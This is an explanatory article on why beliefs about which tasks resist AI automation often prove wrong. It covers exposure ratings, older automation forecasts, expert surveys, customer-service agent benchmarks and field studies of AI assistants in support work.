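# Why practitioner beliefs about which tasks resist AI automation often turn out wrong

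## What does it mean to say that a task resists automation?

Automation means a machine does a task in a person's place. Predictions about which tasks machines will take over and which will stay with people come mainly from practitioners and AI experts. Practitioners are the people who do the work, such as support agents, recruiters, software developers and lawyers. AI experts research or build AI systems and may know little about the job they are judging.

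In late 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that runs on a large language model (a program that learns from huge amounts of text to produce text of its own). Office workers now use such software, and researchers have measured its effects. Their results contradict many earlier predictions. People have often underestimated what AI can do and overestimated how much time it saves and how many jobs it removes. These errors come partly from wording, because "AI cannot do this" can be a claim about a machine's ability, about costs, about what companies will choose, or about employment.

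### Tasks, jobs and exposure ratings

The economist David Autor defines a task as "a unit of work activity that produces output". Moving an object, doing a calculation and resolving a discrepancy all count, according to a review of automation forecasts by the research group Epoch AI. A job is a bundle of tasks. The usual catalogue of tasks is O*NET, a database sponsored by the US Department of Labor that covers 923 occupations. The 2026 edition of its *Task Statements* has 18,838 entries.

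O*NET lists 15 tasks for customer service representatives. One is to resolve service or billing complaints, such as by refunding money or adjusting a bill. Representatives also keep records of each contact, sell additional services, and refer grievances they cannot settle to another department. A tool that handles refunds well may not help with any of the other tasks.

AI can change a task without taking it over. Software automates the handling of a complaint if it reads the complaint, checks the account and issues the refund, but it only assists if a human agent does these things while the software drafts the reply. Epoch AI adds a third category, deskilling, where a tool lowers the skill that a task requires, and notes that much of the research on measuring automation does not carefully separate the three.

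Many published figures about which jobs AI might affect are exposure ratings, which are judgments of how far AI could speed up or do an occupation's tasks, whether or not anyone uses it that way. The best-known ratings come from *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), in which Eloundou and colleagues had people and OpenAI's GPT-4 judge O\*NET tasks. A task counted as directly exposed if a chatbot could at least halve the time it took at equivalent quality, meaning that the recipient would not notice or care that AI had helped. A task counted half as much if the saving depended on additional software that had not yet been developed.

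That half credit is a convention, and changing it can greatly change an occupation's score. An occupation might spend 20% of its time on directly exposed tasks, 50% on tasks that need additional software, and 30% on tasks that AI cannot speed up enough. Its score would be 0.2 if the software-dependent tasks count for nothing, 0.45 if they count for half, and 0.7 if they count in full. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, ran this calculation on the 2023 ratings for the whole US workforce. They found 5.5 million workers in occupations scoring above 0.5 with no credit, 36.2 million with half credit and 74.1 million with full credit. Data cannot settle which figure is correct, because the choice is about how much unbuilt software should count today.

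A job's measured exposure also depends on whether one counts tasks or working time. Among the tasks of actuaries, 37% are rated highly exposed, but *Estimating time spent on work tasks* (2026) estimates that these tasks take up 89% of their working time. The choice of rater also matters. In *AI Exposure Scores*, Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026) describe an attempt to repeat the 2023 rating with three newer models, whose average exposure scores differed by a factor of 3.6. They call such scores "signals, not forecasts" and note that Eloundou and colleagues themselves doubted whether occupations break down entirely into tasks.

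An exposure rating estimates whether a machine is able to do a task. Someone makes that estimate by reading a description of the task, usually without testing a machine on it. Mouchel and colleagues state that exposure is not displacement, adoption or a wage forecast.

### Four claims behind "AI cannot do this"

Consider a support agent who says that AI cannot deal with billing complaints. The agent could mean any of the following.

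| Claim | Applied to billing complaints | What would show it to be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | AI fails when someone tests it on a complaint | Test results on realistic complaints, with a pass mark fixed beforehand |
| Savings | AI saves no time or money in real work | Time, cost and errors for complete cases, with and without AI |
| Deployment | Companies will not let AI handle complaints | Records of who or what handled them |
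| Jobs | Support agents will keep their jobs | Employment and hours over several years |

**Capability.** Suppose a customer writes that a company has charged her twice. Someone has to find the account, establish what happened, apply the refund policy and correct the charge. Developers test AI on similar simulated cases. In τ-bench, a widely used test, the AI gets company rules and tools for looking up and changing orders, while a second language model plays the customer. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) lists the typical failures: incorrect information, policy violations, unfinished transactions and misunderstandings of what the customer wants.

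Leading models now routinely pass more than 80% of the airline, retail and telecom tasks in this family of tests, according to *τ-knowledge* (2026) from Sierra, a company that sells AI agents for customer service. Sierra then made a harder version set in a bank, where the AI must search 698 internal documents to handle requests such as a disputed transaction. The best model passed only 25.5% of these tasks in March 2026, and GPT-5.5 later reached 37.4%. The top score is 51.3% on Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, which uses the same tasks in a different set-up. So the capability claim is wrong for simple complaints with clear rules, but has been much closer to right for complicated ones.

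Tests also have faults. *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of τ-bench, notes that the original still contains unsolvable tasks and that its way of combining scores overstates some models' performance.

An AI system can pass a test and still save no time, because somebody has to check its work and fix its mistakes. The usual measure is the time change, the percentage by which AI lengthens or shortens a task. If handling a complaint takes 20 minutes without AI, finishing in 15 minutes with AI is a 25% saving, and taking 25 minutes is a 25% slowdown.

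How much time AI appears to save depends heavily on whether the measurement includes checking and fixing its output. When OpenAI announced GDPval, its test of AI on professional tasks, it said that leading models could do the work roughly 100 times faster than experts. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) compares this with the figure in the GDPval paper itself, which includes the time an expert spends reviewing the output and redoing what fails. By that measure, the work goes 1.12 to 1.39 times as fast with GPT-5 as without it.

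Lijo argues that time saved means little unless one also counts the additional errors that get through, and proposes a break-even price for them:

break-even cost of an error = minutes saved per task ÷ additional errors per task

If AI saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three more errors per hundred tasks, it saves time overall only if an error takes less than 600 minutes (18 ÷ 0.03), or ten hours, to correct. A wrong refund that leads to one more phone call takes far less than that, but one that ends in a legal dispute may take more.

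Some evidence suggests that AI is poorly suited to helping with customer complaints. Suh and Oh (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, surveyed 5,512 Korean workers in mid-2025. Those who had used AI in the previous week reported 3.8% less working time on average. But of the 156 tasks with enough answers to analyze, ten took longer with AI, mainly coordinating physical work and handling customer complaints. The workers estimated the times themselves, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

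A task may resist automation because companies don't deploy a tool that could do it economically. Before using such a tool, a company has to connect it to its billing system, reorganize work around it, and decide whether to trust software to give customers money. *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (Ng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) observes that chatbots are common for routine, rule-based support, while emotionally demanding complaints still depend heavily on human agents. This describes deployment in 2026 and may not hold in 2030.

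**Jobs.** Even full automation of billing complaints would leave the other 14 tasks on O\*NET's list. Suppose a firm's 100 agents spend a tenth of their hours on billing complaints, and AI takes over all of these complaints. The remaining work needs 90 agents, so ten jobs are at risk unless that work grows. If it grows by about 11%, perhaps because better service attracts customers, the firm needs 100 agents again. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) makes the general point that the effect on employment depends on how much work the technology automates, how strongly demand responds to lower prices, and whether new tasks appear.

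A customer service agent who said in 2022, "AI will never settle a billing complaint, so my job is safe", was wrong about the complaint but may still be right about the job. The official projection in O\*NET's entry is that employment in the occupation, close to three million in 2022, will fall by at least 2% by 2032, but that projection could be wrong. An agent can also be right about the task and still lose the job, if managers overrate an AI system, cut staff, and leave customers with a system that handles complaints badly.

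### What different kinds of study can show

A **randomized trial** assigns people or tasks to AI or no AI by chance. With enough of them, the two groups should be otherwise alike, so researchers can attribute the average difference in results to the AI. Lijo explains that a trial in which each task is done once cannot show how much time AI saved on any particular task, and gives only a range for the share of tasks on which AI helped. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that over 70% of the experiments in their review used simple, well-defined tasks. Productivity gains were about 20–60% in controlled trials and 15–30% in workplace experiments.

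In a **staggered rollout**, an organization gives a tool to different groups on different dates, and researchers compare the groups that have it with those still waiting. The comparison covers real work over months, including the time people need to learn the tool. It is weaker if managers gave the tool first to the teams they expected to do well with it.

**Usage data** are records of what people do with an AI system. They are good evidence that people use AI for a task, but a lack of recorded use is poor evidence that they don't, since they may use a competitor's product or software their employer runs privately. Mouchel and colleagues matched O\*NET tasks to records from Anthropic's Claude, and only 7.6% of the tasks showed any measured use. Tasks with fewer than 100 observations were counted as zero. The records also provide little evidence about whether the work got faster or better.

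A **survey of opinion** shows what people believe, or what they say happened to them. It can cover a whole economy cheaply, as the Korean survey did, but nobody times the work. Surveys are most useful for recording what a group thought on a given date, before anyone knew the answer.

### How to score a belief

People can check a belief that a task resists automation only if it includes a date, a standard of quality and a measured outcome. For example, in January 2028 anyone can check the prediction that "by the end of 2027, no AI system will pass 90% of the tasks in Sierra's banking test." The claim "AI can't handle complaints" includes none of the three.

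The standard deserves particular care, because the same performance can pass or fail depending on what one counts. Ng and colleagues tested seven models on simulated complaints from airlines, hotels, restaurants, retailers and delivery services. With GPT-5 as the service agent, the simulated customers accepted a resolution in 95% to 99% of cases, depending on the industry. An AI judge that rated how fairly the agent had treated the customer gave it only 3.4 to 3.7 points out of 5. Many of the models offered compensation before they had found out what had gone wrong. By the standard of a closed case this is nearly perfect work; a manager who watches the refund budget, or a customer who wanted someone to listen, would see it differently. (GPT-5 was more than a year old when the paper appeared, so the scores are also no guide to the best models of late 2026.)

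The standard for automation also includes consistency. In Sierra's banking test, GPT-5.5 passed 37.4% of tasks on the first try but only 20.6% when it had to succeed on all four attempts.

A claim that a task resists automation has to be tested against the kind of outcome it describes. A high test score refutes a claim about what AI is capable of, but not a claim about jobs. Epoch AI warns that predictions that ignore deployment can be hard to falsify. If people keep doing a task, the forecaster can always reply that AI could have done it in principle.

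Someone who says that AI cannot do a task yet is making a nowcast, a judgment of what present technology can do, and present evidence is enough to check it. A bank manager who said in March 2026 that AI could not yet handle most of the requests in Sierra's test was right. If a model passes nearly all of them in 2028, the manager's statement will still have been right when it was made, and it would be unfair to count it as a failed forecast. Saying that AI will never do a task is much riskier, because one system that meets the standard refutes the claim and no amount of waiting can confirm it. Many older statements about AI do not say which of the two their author meant, and some famous ratings of jobs at risk were nowcasts by AI researchers that readers took as forecasts.

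Practitioners' best-known mistakes are also a poor guide to how often they are wrong, because people repeat confident predictions that failed for years and have little reason to mention those that came true. A support manager who correctly said in 2023 that angry customers would still be talking to a person in 2025 gave nobody a reason to write about it. Failed predictions of mass unemployment are remembered for the same reason as failed predictions of what machines could never do. Twenty famous errors could come from 25 predictions or from 2,000, and a list of the errors doesn't show which.

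Such a list can help explain how people go wrong, but it doesn't give an error rate. Calculating one requires every prediction that a defined group made, including the correct and boring ones, recorded before the outcome. Surveys that ask everyone the same dated question come closest. A 2022 survey reviewed by Epoch AI recorded answers from 738 AI researchers, and those answers will count whether or not anyone remembers them.

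## Which tasks did experts expect to stay with people before 2023?

Before ChatGPT, the best-known judgments about which work machines could not do came from economists and AI researchers, who generally expected writing, persuading and original thinking to stay with people. Four groups who made such judgments between 2004 and 2022 published enough about their methods to show how they reached them. They disagreed partly because each group asked a different question.

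### Work without rules

In 2004 the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane published *The New Division of Labor*, a book about what work computers would leave for people. Levy and Murnane (2005) condensed the argument in a paper, *How Computerized Work and Globalization Shape Human Skill Demands*. They explain that a computer can take over a task on two conditions: the information must come in a form the computer can use, and someone must be able to express the processing as rules.

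Some rules are deductive. An airport kiosk, for example, checks whether a credit card number matches a reservation before it prints a boarding pass. Other rules are inductive, meaning a statistical model estimates them from past cases. Levy and Murnane's example is software from the mortgage company Fannie Mae that uses fourteen items on an application to estimate the chance that the borrower will default.

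They argued that many tasks fit neither kind of rule, "at least today", such as writing a convincing legal brief or turning a truck left against oncoming traffic. The driver combines what he sees and hears with what he feels through the brake pedal and steering wheel, and he could not explain how he does it.

Levy and Murnane expected two kinds of mental work to stay with people, expert thinking and complex communication. Course notes on MIT OpenCourseWare define expert thinking as solving problems for which there are no rules, as a doctor, a chef or a car mechanic does when something new comes up. Complex communication means conveying a particular interpretation of information, as a salesperson does.

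The paper illustrates expert thinking with a new Ford whose power seat does not work. A diagnostic tool checks for the faults that engineers foresaw, so if the car's electronics interact in an unforeseen way, the tool finds nothing and the technician has to work out the cause. The paper illustrates communication with the telephone system at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which could connect callers who stated a first and last name. A caller who asked for a physics professor, "Smith, I think her name is", would have posed a much harder problem.

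Levy and Murnane counted neural networks among the inductive rules. Today's language models are neural networks that learn from examples, so the theory did not exclude them. Levy and Murnane were wrong about which tasks such a network could learn. Their phrase "at least today" also limited their list to the present. But they advised schools to teach children to solve problems that have no known rules, which makes sense only if the list stays accurate for many years.

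### From 70 labels to 702 occupations

Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*, thought that this account already underestimated machines. They quote the 2004 book's claim that "it is hard to imagine discovering the set of rules" behind a left turn, and point out that Google announced self-driving Toyotas six years later. They expected machines to take over truck driving and legal writing soon. In their view, only three "engineering bottlenecks" prevented the automation of almost any task with enough data.

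The first was perception and manipulation. Robots had trouble recognizing objects in clutter, gripping irregular ones and recovering after they dropped something. This made homes harder for them than warehouses, where Amazon's robots navigated by reading bar-code stickers on the floor.

Frey and Osborne also expected tasks that require creative intelligence to stay with people. They thought it would be easy to write a program that produces something new, but hard to define what makes a new thing good in terms a program could use.

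Frey and Osborne's category of social intelligence covered negotiation, persuasion and care. They cited the Loebner Prize, an annual contest in which judges converse by text with a program and a person and try to tell them apart. The programs kept failing to pass as human, and they thought this was because the programs lacked the common sense that people have but find hard to articulate. Frey and Osborne thought computers were unlikely to replace people in work involving any of the three within a decade or two.

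To turn this into numbers, they and a group of machine learning researchers read O\*NET's descriptions of 70 occupations, chosen because they felt most confident about them. They labelled an occupation 1 if existing equipment, given enough data, could do all of its tasks, and 0 if not. According to Sampson's *Predicting Job Automation*, 37 occupations received a 1 and 33 a 0.

They then described every occupation by nine O\*NET ratings that stood for the bottlenecks, such as finger dexterity, originality and persuasion. A statistical model learned how the nine ratings went together with the 70 labels. It gave each of 702 occupations a score, *f*, and converted the score into a probability:

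probability of automation = 1 / (1 + e^(−f))

A score of 0 means a probability of 50%, and a score of 3 means about 95%. These are some of the results in their appendix:

| Occupation | Researchers' label | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers | 0 | 3.5% |
| Software developers, applications | none | 4.2% |
| Software developers, systems software | none | 13% |
| Customer service representatives | none | 55% |
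| Heavy truck drivers | none | 79% |
| Taxi drivers and chauffeurs | 1 | 89% |
| Accountants and auditors | 1 | 94% |
| Paralegals and legal assistants | 1 | 94% |

For lawyers, accountants and paralegals, the probability mostly reflects the label Frey and Osborne assigned. The model's estimate could also differ from a label, because they treated their labels as error-prone. They labelled waiters 0, meaning not automatable, but the model estimated a 94% probability of automation.

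The researchers tested the model 100 times by training it on half of the labels and having it predict the other half. It scored 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This is good evidence that they labelled similar occupations in similar ways, but it doesn't show that they were right about what machines could do. Sampson notes that the labels appear to rest on subjective judgment, without current or historical data on automation.

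The probabilities also fit poorly with some of the paper's text. Frey and Osborne wrote that the work of software engineers "may soon largely be computerisable", yet their model gave application developers a 4.2% probability of computerisation. The model used only the nine ratings, so their argument about code did not affect the result. The low figure for lawyers is easier to reconcile with their prediction about legal writing, because the probability refers to the whole job and lawyers do much besides writing.

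The paper became famous for its estimate that 47% of US employment was in occupations with a probability of automation above 70%. Frey and Osborne wrote that machines could take over these jobs in "perhaps a decade or two". This time span was their own interpretation rather than an estimate from the model, because the labels concerned equipment that already existed. They expressly declined to estimate how many jobs would actually be lost. They also found that the probability fell steeply as pay and education rose, and concluded that low-paid workers would need to acquire creative and social skills.

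### Asking more AI experts

Osborne returned to the question with Duckworth and Graham in *Inferring Work Task Automatability from AI Expert Evidence* (2019), a survey of a larger group of 156 experts in machine learning, robotics and AI. Each expert saw five occupations, with the five most important tasks of each, and was asked, "Do you believe that technology exists today that could automate these tasks?" The experts gave 4,599 answers on a scale from 1 (not automatable today) to 4 (completely automatable today).

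This was explicitly a nowcast, an estimate of what technology could do at the time. Duckworth and colleagues had already presented the same ratings at a workshop in 2018, so the ratings describe the technology of 2018 at the latest.

The researchers combined the ratings, giving more weight to experts who tended to agree with the others, and used a model to extend them to 2,067 work activities. Production work was rated most automatable, at 3.40, just ahead of office and administrative work at 3.30. Sales scored 3.16. Education (1.72), legal work (1.98) and management (2.17) were at the low end, with computing (2.42) and the arts (2.44) somewhat higher. Duckworth and colleagues highlighted office and sales work, which employed about 38 million Americans, because public debate had concentrated on factories and transport. As in 2013, the best-paid occupations tended to be the least automatable.

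The model behind these averages was not very accurate. Its estimates came within half a point of the experts' combined rating for 64.5% of activities, compared with 57.5% for guessing the average rating every time.

Some individual ratings are more informative than the averages. The experts gave the lowest possible rating, 1.0, to hiring staff and to communicating with customers to resolve complaints. The model rated resolving complaints higher, at 2.31. It also gave a perfect 4.0 to repairing textiles and clothes, which is hard to believe because the technology still struggled with soft materials. In the model, work requiring more programming was less automatable, and Duckworth and colleagues remarked that the experts who answered were "relatively safe, or misperceive themselves to be".

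The last major exercise before ChatGPT used more realistic tasks and far fewer people. In July 2022 the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, asked 12 computer scientists about 13 tasks from German and US exams that certify workers such as dental assistants, cosmetologists and nurses. The experts could count any technique that researchers had demonstrated, even if no company used it. They rated their confidence that AI could carry out each task, in steps from 0% to 100%.

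Kalamova's *Assessing AI capabilities on occupational tests* reports that 12 experts' average confidence that AI could do a task ranged from 10% to 92% across 13 tasks. At least seven experts agreed on nine of the tasks, judging four feasible for AI and five not. But the experts differed greatly in their general optimism. One averaged 30% confidence across all tasks and another 73%, so a different panel of 12 could easily have produced different figures.

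The experts also judged the steps within each task. They thought AI could look up terminology and use correct grammar. They considered it a moderate challenge for AI to write concisely and in a way that suited the reader and the purpose, and a great challenge to communicate with patients or present new ideas. Among physical steps, they thought AI could select materials but could not place curling rods correctly in someone's hair.

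The experts were generally more confident that AI could do tasks with short descriptions than tasks with long ones. They had 35% confidence that it could do a manicure, which the materials described briefly, and 19% that it could do a chemical wave, which the materials described in detail. Kalamova suggests that a short description may leave out what makes a task difficult, or that the tasks with short descriptions may really have been easier, since a manicure doesn't involve putting chemicals on a customer's head. Thirteen tasks are too few to determine which explanation is right.

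If short descriptions do make work look easier, the problem extends well beyond this study. O\*NET typically describes a task in a single sentence, and Frey and Osborne, Duckworth's experts and the raters for *GPTs are GPTs* all worked from O\*NET.

The OECD's experts also acknowledged that they knew little about some of the jobs. Several searched the internet to find out what cosmetic and nursing procedures involve. In September, the OECD had the experts rate nine of the tasks again, this time by separate capabilities such as dexterity and language. The results only partly matched the July ratings, and the experts found the new scale confusing.

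OpenAI released ChatGPT a few months after the July survey. In later meetings, the experts said ChatGPT handled language more fluently and with more sense of context than earlier systems, and had overcome some of the moderate challenges. They thought it was still weak at following complex instructions, handling several kinds of input at once, and reliably producing anything new.

### Why well-paid work moved to the top of the list

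In *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), Eloundou and colleagues generally rated higher-paid occupations as more exposed. Frey and Osborne had found the opposite, as had Duckworth and colleagues.

Autor and Thompson's lecture slides, *Expertise* (2026), reproduce some of the results. In the average occupation, about 14% of tasks were directly exposed. Counting each task that needs additional software as half an exposed task raised the share to between 30% and 34%. Exposure was high in occupations that produce text or code and in those that process routine information.

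Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues later compared exposure measures from several studies and similarly found that the measures converge on high-wage jobs.

Part of this reversal happened because software had become able to write, but the question had also changed. Frey and Osborne asked whether any computer-controlled equipment, including robots, could do an entire job. The 2023 raters considered only language models and software built on them, and asked about time saved on single tasks.

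Frey and Osborne estimated the probability that a whole job would be automated, while the newer ranking measures how exposed a job's tasks are to language models, so the newer ranking doesn't simply correct the older one. Frey and Osborne gave roofers a 90% probability of automation. Most of a roofer's work will still be rated as unexposed, however good or bad robots may be, because a language model cannot lay shingles. A lawyer who can draft documents in half the time has many exposed tasks, but this does not contradict Frey and Osborne's estimate of 3.5% for the whole job.

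Well-paid workers also can't tell from high exposure whether they will lose from it. Autor and Thompson argue that the effect depends on which tasks a machine takes over. If it takes over the tasks that require expertise, more people can do the job, so employment tends to grow while pay stagnates or falls. If it takes over the simple tasks, the remaining work requires more expertise and pays better, but fewer people are qualified to do it.

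### Which judgments were right?

**Writing and conversation.** The expectation that these tasks would stay with people has proved wrong about what AI can do. Language models can write for a given reader and purpose, which the OECD's experts considered a moderate challenge in July 2022. Their scores on simulated customer service show that they can also cope with callers who don't state a first and last name. They picked up much of common sense and good taste from text, whereas Frey and Osborne had assumed that someone would need to spell these out for a computer.

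The experts were wrong about less than it may seem. Those who rated complaints as impossible to automate were judging the technology of the time, so later progress doesn't count against them. Frey and Osborne's low probabilities for lawyers and developers are for entire jobs, and a system that drafts contracts or writes code does only part of either job. Their 3.8% for writers and authors looks more doubtful, because del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report that demand on online labor markets for skills that AI easily replaces, such as writing and translation, fell by 20% to 50%.

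Working with people in person requires more than conversing by text. A nurse who explains a procedure to a frightened patient also watches the patient's face and adjusts what her hands are doing. An AI system's success with simulated customers is weak evidence that it could do this.

**Dexterity and physical care.** Sampson goes too far in writing that recent advances in robotics have disproved the old belief that manual dexterity resists automation. In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* that a humanoid robot running its models had picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success, but this was a proof of concept in a factory, the kind of controlled setting that the OECD's experts had considered easiest for robots.

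General-purpose language models do worse. In the same month, Artificial Analysis's *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* had them control a simulated humanoid in ten tasks. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. Neither test required a robot to wash, lift or treat a living person. Frey and Osborne said the problems of perception and manipulation were unlikely to be fully solved within a decade or two, and 13 years later they still have not been.

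But their probabilities of automation often didn't reflect this bottleneck. They gave registered nurses 0.9% and hairdressers 11%, but manicurists and landscaping workers 95% and restaurant cooks 96%. Nine years later, the OECD's experts had only 35% confidence that AI could do a manicure.

In Frey and Osborne's averages, occupations in the high-risk group scored 36 for manual dexterity, against 22 in the low-risk group. Because of the labels used to train their model, jobs that required skilled hands had, on the whole, a higher predicted risk of automation. Finger dexterity was also a slight sign of automatability in Duckworth and colleagues' model. So the AI experts correctly described dexterity as an obstacle to automation, but overestimated machines when they rated manual jobs.

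**Driving.** Levy and Murnane found it hard to imagine a computer making a left turn in traffic, but Google's cars were on the road within six years. A widespread service took much longer. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, now gives more than half a million driverless rides a week on city streets, as Fortune reported in November 2026 in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. Waymo found that over more than 270 million driverless miles, its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

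That is about 22 years after the book and 13 years after Frey and Osborne gave taxi drivers an 89% probability of automation. Their "decade or two" runs until 2033, so the prediction could still come true on time. Waymo's passenger service is little evidence for or against their 79% estimate for drivers of heavy trucks, the kind of vehicle in Levy and Murnane's example of a driver making a turn.

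Like the broken power seat, the remaining difficulties involve events that the engineers did not plan for. On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, and Waymo then paused its freeway rides across the country. Several cars had driven into a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. In 2013, Frey and Osborne had written that researchers had already developed methods for handling roadworks.

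## What did AI do to customer support work?

People who run customer support have held two opposed beliefs about AI: that an upset customer needs a person, and that chatbots will soon replace most agents. Companies have used language models in support since 2020, so there are now measured results to compare with both beliefs.

### Two opposed beliefs

The first belief has expert backing. Frey and Osborne listed social intelligence among their bottlenecks, and Duckworth's AI experts gave resolving complaints the lowest possible rating for automation. The research firm Gartner still held a similar view in September 2025, when its analyst Kathy Ross called human agents "irreplaceable when it comes to handling nuanced situations" (Gartner, 2025).

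The best-known advocate of the second belief is Sebastian Siemiatkowski, chief executive of Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay later. According to Finextra, in 2024 he wanted to shrink Klarna's whole workforce from 3,800 to 2,000, largely by using AI. That December he told Bloomberg that AI could already do every job people do.

In June 2025, Gartner predicted that half of the organizations expecting to cut their customer service staff significantly would abandon those plans by 2027. In September, it added that no Fortune 500 company would have eliminated human customer service entirely by 2028. In February 2026, it predicted that half of the companies that had attributed staff cuts to AI would rehire people for similar work under different job titles by 2027.

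It is too early to score these forecasts, and some will be hard to score at all. Someone would need to list the companies that planned "significant" cuts and decide which had abandoned those plans. The Fortune 500 forecast is clear but very easy to fulfil, since it would come true even if every company kept only ten agents.

The two beliefs are also partly compatible, since a company could replace most of its agents and keep a few for upset customers. Ross herself expected fewer agents, and in a Gartner poll of 163 service leaders in March 2025, 95% planned to keep some.

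### An assistant that learned from the best agents

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023), the best-known study of AI in customer support, examines a tool introduced about two years before ChatGPT. The study, published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2025, used data on 5,172 agents at a large American firm that sells software to small businesses. The agents, most of them in the Philippines, answered technical questions by text chat, and an average chat took about 40 minutes.

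The tool used a recent version of GPT, OpenAI's family of language models. The tool's developer trained the model further on the firm's past chats, labeled with whether the agent had solved the problem, how long it took, and whether the agent was a top performer. During a chat, the tool suggested replies and linked to technical documents. Only the agent saw the suggestions, and the agent could send, edit or ignore them.

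The firm introduced the tool in stages, mainly between fall 2020 and the following winter. Agents first needed a three-hour training session, which only two people gave, and the firm had bought a limited number of licenses, so members of the same team got access at different times. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used this staggered rollout to estimate how much each agent's results changed with the tool, adjusting for experience.

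Measuring changes matters here because the agents who got the tool were already better, resolving 2.0 issues per hour beforehand compared with 1.7 for those who never got it. The tool seems to raise output by 24% before adjusting for differences between individual agents. Adjusting for those differences and for experience lowers the estimated gain to 15%, or 0.30 more issues per hour.

The average chat became 3.7 minutes shorter, and agents handled more chats at once. The share of problems solved and customer satisfaction hardly changed. The firm had also run a small randomized pilot, in which 22 agents got the tool. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found gains of similar size for these agents, but they could not identify the pilot's control group, so they compared the 22 agents with other agents.

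The effect varied widely between agents. The least skilled fifth resolved 36% more issues per hour, while the most skilled fifth did not improve. New agents with the tool performed as well after two months as agents without it did after more than six. The best agents handled slightly more chats per hour, but they solved a slightly smaller share of problems and their customers were slightly less satisfied.

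Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the model passed on skilled agents' tacit knowledge, the know-how that people use but can't fully put into words. For example, the best agents often ask more questions before diagnosing a problem, which takes longer at first but keeps them from solving the wrong one. The model could learn such habits from successful chats without anyone writing them down as rules. Levy and Murnane had expected work to stay with people if its rules couldn't be written down.

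It would also explain why the best agents gained so little, since the suggestions mostly repeated what they already did. The quality of their replies may have slipped because the suggestions distracted them, or because accepting an adequate reply was easier than writing a better one.

Agents followed 38% of the AI's suggestions on average. The 20% of agents who followed the fewest in their first month became about 10% more productive, while the 20% who followed the most gained close to 25%. This fits the explanation that following the suggestions raised productivity, but doesn't prove it, because agents who stood to gain more may have chosen to follow more suggestions.

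Outages provide better evidence on whether agents learned from the suggestions or just copied them. In September 2020, for example, an engineer's load test crashed the software. Agents who were just copying should have returned to their old speed during outages. Those who had used the tool for only a month roughly did, but after three months agents were faster even without it. Only agents who had followed the suggestions closely from the start improved this way, which suggests that they had learned from them. The estimates are imprecise because outages were rare, and they could be biased because outages didn't necessarily happen at random.

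After getting the AI tool, less skilled agents changed their writing more than skilled ones did, and the two groups' messages became more alike. Their similarity rose from 0.55 to 0.61, on a scale where 1 means the same content. For comparison, a skilled agent's own messages from before and after the tool had a similarity of 0.67.

**Customers' tone.** Customers wrote noticeably friendlier messages to agents who had the AI tool, and requests to speak to a manager fell by almost a quarter, from about 6% of chats. The developer had trained the model to favor empathetic replies. So even in 2021, software could help keep customers calm, which many people had considered a purely human skill. But those customers were talking to a person and might have reacted differently to the same words from a chatbot.

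The time saved also depended on how common the problem was. The tool shortened chats about the most common problems by around 10%, moderately rare problems by 14%, and the rarest by 11%. AI systems usually perform best on common problems because they have seen many examples, but human agents also know those problems well and need less help with them. A manager who judged the tool only by its accuracy would have been wrong about where it saved the most time.

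Expert opinion lagged behind this rollout. Support agents had already been sending customers AI-written replies for more than a year when the OECD's panel judged AI's writing in July 2022.

The study covers one firm, one tool and text chats about a fairly stable product. It can't show how the software would have performed without a person to reject its bad suggestions. It also has no data on wages or total employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculate that the firm could handle the same number of problems with 12% fewer working hours, but better service might lead more customers to ask for help.

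### A smaller gain at Alibaba

A later trial shows how much these results depend on the workplace. In *Generative AI in Action*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 5,940 new agents at Taobao, an online marketplace owned by the Chinese company Alibaba. The agents dealt with returns, refunds and similar matters, usually in two or three chats at once. The average chat lasted less than eight minutes.

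For four weeks in early 2024, Alibaba gave about half of the agents, chosen at random, an AI assistant that suggested what the customer's problem was and how to solve it. Agents with the assistant identified the problem about 8% faster, but their chats were only about 1% shorter overall. Customers rated them 0.04 points higher on a five-point scale and were just as likely to come back with the same problem within three days.

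The effect was small partly because agents used the suggestions in only about a fifth of their chats. But even if they had used them in every chat, the estimated saving would have been only about 4%. The assistant also didn't change Alibaba's rules on what agents could offer customers, so a faster diagnosis wouldn't help a customer who wanted a refund the agent had no authority to give.

Ni and colleagues also found that the weakest agents benefited most, but in their study the best agents clearly did worse. They estimate that ratings rose by 0.81 points for the lowest-rated fifth and fell by 0.28 for the highest-rated fifth, whose customers also returned slightly more often. Top agents who used the assistant spent longer in other chats before returning to a waiting customer, so the assistant may have disrupted a routine that worked well.

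These differences may be exaggerated. Agents with unusually bad ratings tend to improve even without AI, and those with unusually good ratings tend to get worse. Among agents with the assistant, the lowest group's average rating rose from 2.18 to 2.98. The estimated effect of the assistant is as large as this whole increase, which would mean that these agents would not have improved at all without it.

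### When AI answers the customer itself

In both studies, a person decided what to send. Later in 2024, Alibaba tested an AI agent that chatted with customers and carried out the necessary steps itself, under human supervision. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports this randomized trial of 647 workers. For 17 days in August, 302 of them supervised the AI while also serving other customers, and 345 handled all their chats themselves.

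The AI worked only on standardized problems, which made up 5.8% of the chats in the study. An older rule-based chatbot had screened all inquiries first and failed to resolve these. Workers could take over from the AI whenever they wanted, and an algorithm handed them a chat when the problem was too hard for the AI or the customer seemed frustrated.

On these standardized problems, chats became about 15% shorter, but ratings fell by 0.41 points out of five. The main analysis showed no clear change in how many customers returned with the same problem within a week, but a second analysis, using hourly instead of daily data, showed an increase.

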